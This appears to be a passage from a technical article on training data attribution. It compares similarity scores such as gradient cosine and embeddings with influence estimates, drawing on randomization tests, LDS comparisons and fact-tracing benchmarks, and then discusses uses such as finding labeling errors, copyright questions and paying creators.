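
### Testing whether the similarity depends on training

In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimal tests for similarity scores. They took the first from research on heatmap explanations. It ranks the training examples by similarity to a test input, once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialized one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the score reflects little of what the network learned.

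The other two tests look at the single most similar training example. One checks whether it belongs to the class that the network predicted. For the other, Hanawa and colleagues merged a dataset's classes at random into two new ones, so that cats and frogs might share a label, and trained networks on the new labels. They then checked whether the most similar example to a cat was also a cat. These are some of the results:

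| Score | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Final features, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers joined, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Loss gradients, inner product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
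| Relative influence functions | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |

The failure of the joined layers matters for the embedding kernel, which uses the same joined list. Early layers probably caused the failure. In a wide random ReLU layer, the cosine between two inputs' activations rises with the cosine between the inputs, so a random network ranks examples much as raw pixels do. If the early layers dominate the joined list and still rank examples this way in the trained network, training hardly changes the overall ranking. Anyone using an embedding kernel can repeat this test for their own choice of layers.

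Passing the test shows that training affects the ranking, but the ranking could still depend on features that the output layer does not use.

The subclass results fit the idea that the final layer drops distinctions the labels don't require. The final features found the right subclass 63.6% of the time, about as often as raw inputs. Gradients did best, but only slightly better than the joined layers, and the scores varied widely around these averages.

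### Why gradient cosine does so well on the class test

Two classes, a and b, are enough to show how labels help the loss gradients. The gradient of the loss for an example labeled a is

−(1 − q) ∇(f_a − f_b)

where q is the probability the network gives to a, and f_a and f_b are the logits. Changing the label to b reverses the direction. If a dataset contains the same photo twice, once labeled "cat" and once "dog", the two gradients have a cosine of −1, although the network computes identical activations for both.

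This is an advantage for measuring influence, because the two copies push the prediction in opposite directions. The conjugate kernel (CK) ignores labels and gives both copies a similarity of 1.

Influence functions, the only family in the table designed to estimate the effect of changing the data, did badly on the class test. Hanawa and colleagues see this as a reason not to use them for similarity-based explanations, since a user would find an explanation like "a cat, because of this dog" nonsensical. But an example from another class can affect a prediction, for instance by moving the boundary between classes. The low score could mean either that the estimates were wrong or that influential examples often look implausible, and the test can't show which.

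Normalization adds to the conflict by making the retrieved examples plausible while removing information about their effect. Dividing by the gradient's length raised the class score from 0.701 to 0.996, because it stops a few examples with very large gradients from ranking first for every input. But the length also reflects how badly the network fits an example, and badly fitted examples can have more influence.

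Bacha and George later chose gradient cosine partly because it had done best on the three tests, and extended it to highlight the regions of a training image that raise the score. In a training photo of a person and a dog, the method highlighted whichever one the test image showed. They also tested their method by masking parts of training images and retraining, which is a more direct test of influence than any of the original three.

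### Comparing scores with retrained networks

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares an attribution method with retraining. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each. For every subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples. The LDS is the correlation between these sums and the behaviour of the retrained models.

An LDS treats duplicates differently from a deletion test. With two copies in the regression above, a subset may contain neither, one or both, and the retrained model predicts 0, 1.60 or 1.78. A method that gives each copy a score of 1 predicts sums of 0, 1 and 2. Because these are in the right order, the method would do well on rank correlation, even though removing one copy from the full dataset has little effect.

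Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, report LDS values for four methods on a network that generates piano music:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK, with ten models | 0.318 |
| TracIn | 0.149 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.112 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.089 |

TRAK, introduced in 2023, compares randomly projected gradients, and TracIn adds up gradient products from several points during training. Based on the squared correlations, TRAK accounts for about 10% of the variation and gradient cosine for about 1%. The method that did best on plausibility therefore predicted the effects of retraining poorly here. This result comes from one music model and could be different for an image classifier.

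All four methods use gradients. Han and colleagues tried embedding-based searches only on a larger audio model, where retraining many copies was infeasible. So we can't tell from their results whether embedding similarity would have scored higher or lower than gradient cosine.

For settings without retraining, Han and colleagues propose checking whether a method gives different answers to different queries. They compute the average absolute correlation between the scores for two queries. On the piano model, this ranged from 0.022 for TRAK to 0.129 for the gradient inner product, and it ranked the four methods in the same order as the LDS, though a random order would match one time in 24. The check is still useful for catching failures. On the audio model, it showed that several methods retrieved almost the same tracks for every query, so their results can't explain a particular output, however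 similar the tracks are to each other.

### Tracing facts to their sources

Language models allow another kind of test, because the training sentences that state a fact can be identified. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned MT5-base on sentences that stated known facts. They kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, then checked whether each method could find the sentences that stated them.

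For each fact, the methods ranked the true sources among up to 300 distractors. Some distractors shared many words with the question, others had the same answer, and the rest were random. Rankings were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a true source always comes first and 50 if the highest-ranked one always comes second. Akyürek and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset of invented entities, each with four names so that the question and its source would share fewer words.

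| Method | Real facts, fine-tuned model | Real facts, pretrained model | Synthetic facts, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 77.6 | not applicable | 87.7 |
| Embeddings | 64.3 | 60.6 | 99.6 |
| Gradients (TracIn) | 48.6 | 62.4 | 100.0 |

Keyword search did best on real facts. Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of the gradient-based method's weaker results to saturation. Once a model has learned a fact, its loss is close to zero and its gradient contains little usable information. On the synthetic facts, which had less word overlap, both model-based methods were nearly perfect.

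The pretrained model serves as a control. It had not yet learned these facts from the fine-tuning sentences, so its scores can't measure how those sentences influenced it. Yet its embeddings found the sources almost as well as the fine-tuned model's, and its gradients did considerably better. Most of the success in finding sources for real facts must therefore come from similarity between the texts.

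The test also counts a training example as a source whenever it states the fact. Real facts had 83 such examples on average and synthetic facts had 62. These are near-duplicates, so removing any one of them would probably change very little. The test measures whether a method can find statements of a fact, but not how much the prediction depended on each one.

### Newer tests of activation similarity

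In later experiments, gradient methods usually did better than keyword search. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared several methods on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. One task was to find 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 training conversations, and the other was to find the training examples that expressed a given fact.

| Method | Toxic examples, precision–recall area | Fact sources found in the top 50 | Fact sources, mean reciprocal rank |
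|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.292 | 0.349 | 0.583 |
| Pythia's activations | 0.404 | 0.376 | 0.791 |
| Separate text encoder | 0.544 | 0.279 | 0.753 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.460 | 0.830 |
| LESS, a gradient method | 0.659 | 0.499 | 0.767 |
| DataInf, an influence estimate | 0.152 | 0.472 | 0.765 |

The precision–recall area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. Activation similarity was far better than chance at finding toxic examples but much worse than LESS. On facts, it was good at ranking one true source near the top but weaker at finding the rest. It was also much faster than LESS, taking 230 seconds on the toxicity task instead of 4,801.

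A separate text encoder beat Pythia's own activations at finding toxic examples, although it had no access to Pythia. A method can evidently do well on this task by recognizing toxic text, whether or not that text affected this particular model. Kachler and colleagues link the task to influence by citing the benchmark it came from, whose creators found that removing toxic examples and retraining made a model's behaviour less toxic. That result supports removing the examples as a group, but it doesn't establish that the highest-ranked example had the largest effect.

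Influcoder is a small text encoder trained to imitate gradient rankings. Kachler and colleagues first compute the cosine between gradients for many pairs of examples, using only a small set of added parameters to reduce computation. They then train the encoder so that the cosines between its embeddings match these values, with an extra term that emphasizes the most influential examples. In a separate test on a four-billion-parameter model, Influcoder scored examples 35 times faster than the quickest gradient method.

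A cosine between embeddings trained for that purpose can therefore carry much of the same information as one between gradients. Ordinary activations don't automatically carry it. In the same ranking test, an activation-based method matched the gradient rankings less well than every gradient method did.

But the encoder can only be as good as its training target, which is the gradient cosine at a single point in training. That cosine lacks the correction for interactions between examples that influence functions attempt, and the piano-music results give a reason to doubt it as a target. Kachler and colleagues also report that the encoder gets much worse on kinds of data it didn't see in training.

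Some evidence also favors activations. Kachler and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an activation-based method chose better fine-tuning data than an influence-based one at larger scales. But a method can choose useful data without estimating the effect of individual examples.

### What gradient similarity responds to

Two gradients may be similar for a reason other than the one an analyst has in mind. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the subject of a question from the format of its answer by rewriting five sets of questions in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and JSON. They then compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

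Alignment was about 0.4 between datasets with the same type of format but different questions, and about 0 between datasets with the same questions in different types of format. This held across eight models from four families, and at every stage of pretraining and later training that was checked.

Kim and colleagues adjust these numbers for noise by dividing the average cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each. If the average cosine within each dataset is 0.1, an average of 0.04 between the datasets becomes 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. Two individual examples with the same format may therefore have gradients nearly at right angles.

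Kim and colleagues also looked at training examples that LESS had selected to improve performance on particular benchmarks. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the data overall. For a benchmark that uses step-by-step reasoning, examples with worked reasoning were 2.4 times as common.

This finding undermines the inference that examples with similar gradients draw on the same knowledge or skills, but it doesn't show that gradients are a poor measure of influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the matching format often improves benchmark scores, so training on single-letter answers may make a model better at giving them. If it does, the gradient correctly reflects an effect of training, and the mistake is to describe that effect as learning about the subject.

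Examples that look like near-duplicates to a reader can also have almost unrelated gradients. This happens when the same history question is paired with a true-or-false answer in one example and a JSON answer in the other, because training has to produce a different output for each.

### Text that the model wrote itself

Most fact-tracing tests start from a correct answer, but users usually want to explain text that the model generated. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested both situations on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They paraphrased 988 of its fine-tuning examples, each a prompt with a completion. Gradient cosine picked the original from five candidates with similar wording 99.3% of the time.

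They then kept the paraphrased prompts but let the model write its own completions. Using gradient cosine, they identified the original only 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Using gradients from selected parts of the network helped only slightly on average, and the best type of component reached about 26%.

This could be a failure of gradient similarity, but the test assumes that the original example should be the most influential. The model also learned from a very large number of other examples, so any single example may have had little effect on what it wrote. Only retraining without the original could show whether the method missed a real influence or correctly found none.

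### How far the methods agree

If representational similarity and influence were nearly the same, methods based on each should rank training examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning tasks. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text encoders or word overlap.

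They measured agreement in three ways. The first compares the similarities that the methods assign to pairs of documents. It centers each method's Gram matrix, treats it as a list of numbers, and takes the cosine between the lists. The second is the rank correlation between the methods' scores for a given test document. The third uses the difference between two training documents' scores under one method to predict which of them the other method ranks higher.

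Methods in the same family often had similar Gram matrices, though their rankings agreed less well. Rank correlation between gradient methods and text encoders was negligible. On the third measure, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, only pairs within a family were consistently above 75%. Between families, only pairs of a text encoder and word overlap exceeded 65%.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different methods often do equally well in practice because they can agree on which of two examples matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking. However, the pairs are drawn at random from all the documents, so the share that two methods put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between their full rankings. Agreement on these pairs therefore measures the same thing as agreement on the full ranking.

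The predictor's accuracy can be high even when the average correlation is low, because the predictor has one weight, fitted separately for each test document, and a negative weight reverses the order. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2. If two methods have τ = 0.6 for half the test documents and τ = −0.6 for the other half, their average correlation is 0, but the accuracy is about 80%.

This may explain why gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible rank correlation but high accuracy on pairs. A method that sometimes reverses the other method's order is a poor substitute for it, since the examples it ranks highest could be those the other ranks lowest. An analyst would have to run the other method to find out whether to reverse the list.

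The disagreement doesn't show which method is better, and Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models to find out. Their results are for text generation with small added sets of trainable parameters, so agreement could be higher for an ordinary classifier. But for language models of this kind, an analyst can't assume that documents with similar activations or embeddings are also the ones a gradient-based method would select.

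### Two standards for an explanation

On one view, representational similarity is a legitimate explanation in its own right. A doctor may explain a diagnosis by describing earlier patients with the same symptoms, without claiming that the diagnosis would have been different if one of them had never existed. In the same way, similar training examples show where an input lies among the cases the network has organized. The duplicate image is an excellent example by this standard, because no precedent could be closer.

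Madsen and colleagues take a version of this position for Steerling-8B, whose training-data feature they call "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The feature searches about 11 billion pieces of text for those most similar to the model's output. A different model produced the stored embeddings, so a small network first maps Steerling's internal representation into that model's embedding space. The search can therefore return texts that are close to the output in that space, even if they would not be close in Steerling's own.

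In their check of this search, a stored text appeared among its own ten nearest results 96.8% of the time, which shows that compressing the index did little damage. The check doesn't test the translation step or whether the retrieved texts affected the output.

The opposing position is that an explanation which names training data must predict what would happen if that data changed. Otherwise, it only lists similar items without showing that they influenced the prediction. Supporters can cite the duplicate, the deer photos and the weak agreement between methods. Their standard can also show that an explanation is wrong, whereas almost any retrieved example can look reasonable after the fact.

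However, this standard doesn't give each example a single, definite influence. If an example appears twice, removing one copy, removing both, and adding one to a dataset that has neither all have different effects. Retraining also adds randomness to the measured effect. The best LDS in the piano-music comparison was 0.318, so current estimates of influence can also be poor explanations.

The axioms of Tsai and colleagues can't be used to choose between the two positions, because a score can satisfy them whether it measures similarity or influence. Both an ordinary CK attribution and the exact effect of deleting a point from a ridge regression have the weight-times-kernel form that the axioms require.

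The two positions conflict less if an analyst claims only that the network represents the examples as similar to the input. This requires only the first of the four claims to hold, and the analyst can test it without retraining. Similarity alone can't show that the network made the prediction because of those examples, since that requires all four claims to hold.

### What each kind of score is good for

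Similarity is the natural choice for showing precedents to users, but there is little evidence of how it affects them. Hanawa and colleagues justify their class test with research showing that people tend to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and they used automatic tests instead of observing users. Madsen and colleagues ran a human study, but it was about the labels of the model's concepts, not the retrieved texts. A more useful study would measure whether similar examples help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, because examples that raise confidence equally in both could be harmful.

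Similarity is also enough for checking a factual claim. If a language model states a date and a search finds a reliable document with the same date, the document supports the claim even if the model learned it elsewhere. But the search doesn't show where the model got its information.

Similarity can help find labeling errors by revealing two nearly identical photos with different labels. At least one label is probably wrong, whatever effect the photos had on training. Gradients of the loss help differently, by showing which examples push a prediction towards the wrong answer.

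Copyright disputes can involve both similarity and influence. Han and colleagues note that courts compare aspects of music such as melody, harmony and rhythm, and protect specific expression more than general style. A similarity score for each aspect can help show what two songs share. But it isn't evidence that a model learned the shared passage from a particular song, since that song may resemble hundreds of others in the training data.

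Paying creators for their influence on a prediction requires a measure that accounts for duplicates. If two record labels supply the same recording, deleting either copy may have almost no effect, so payments based on single deletions would give both labels almost nothing. A Shapley value would divide the joint contribution between them, but it is hard to estimate for a large model.

An analyst who wants to remove the cause of a harmful behaviour needs to test a change to the training data. Similarity can supply a shortlist of examples to remove, including near-duplicates, which should be removed together. The analyst can then retrain the model without the whole group, retrain it without a random group of the same size, and compare the results, using several random seeds for each. If removing the similar examples changes the behaviour no more than removing the random ones, there is no evidence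 that the similar examples caused it.
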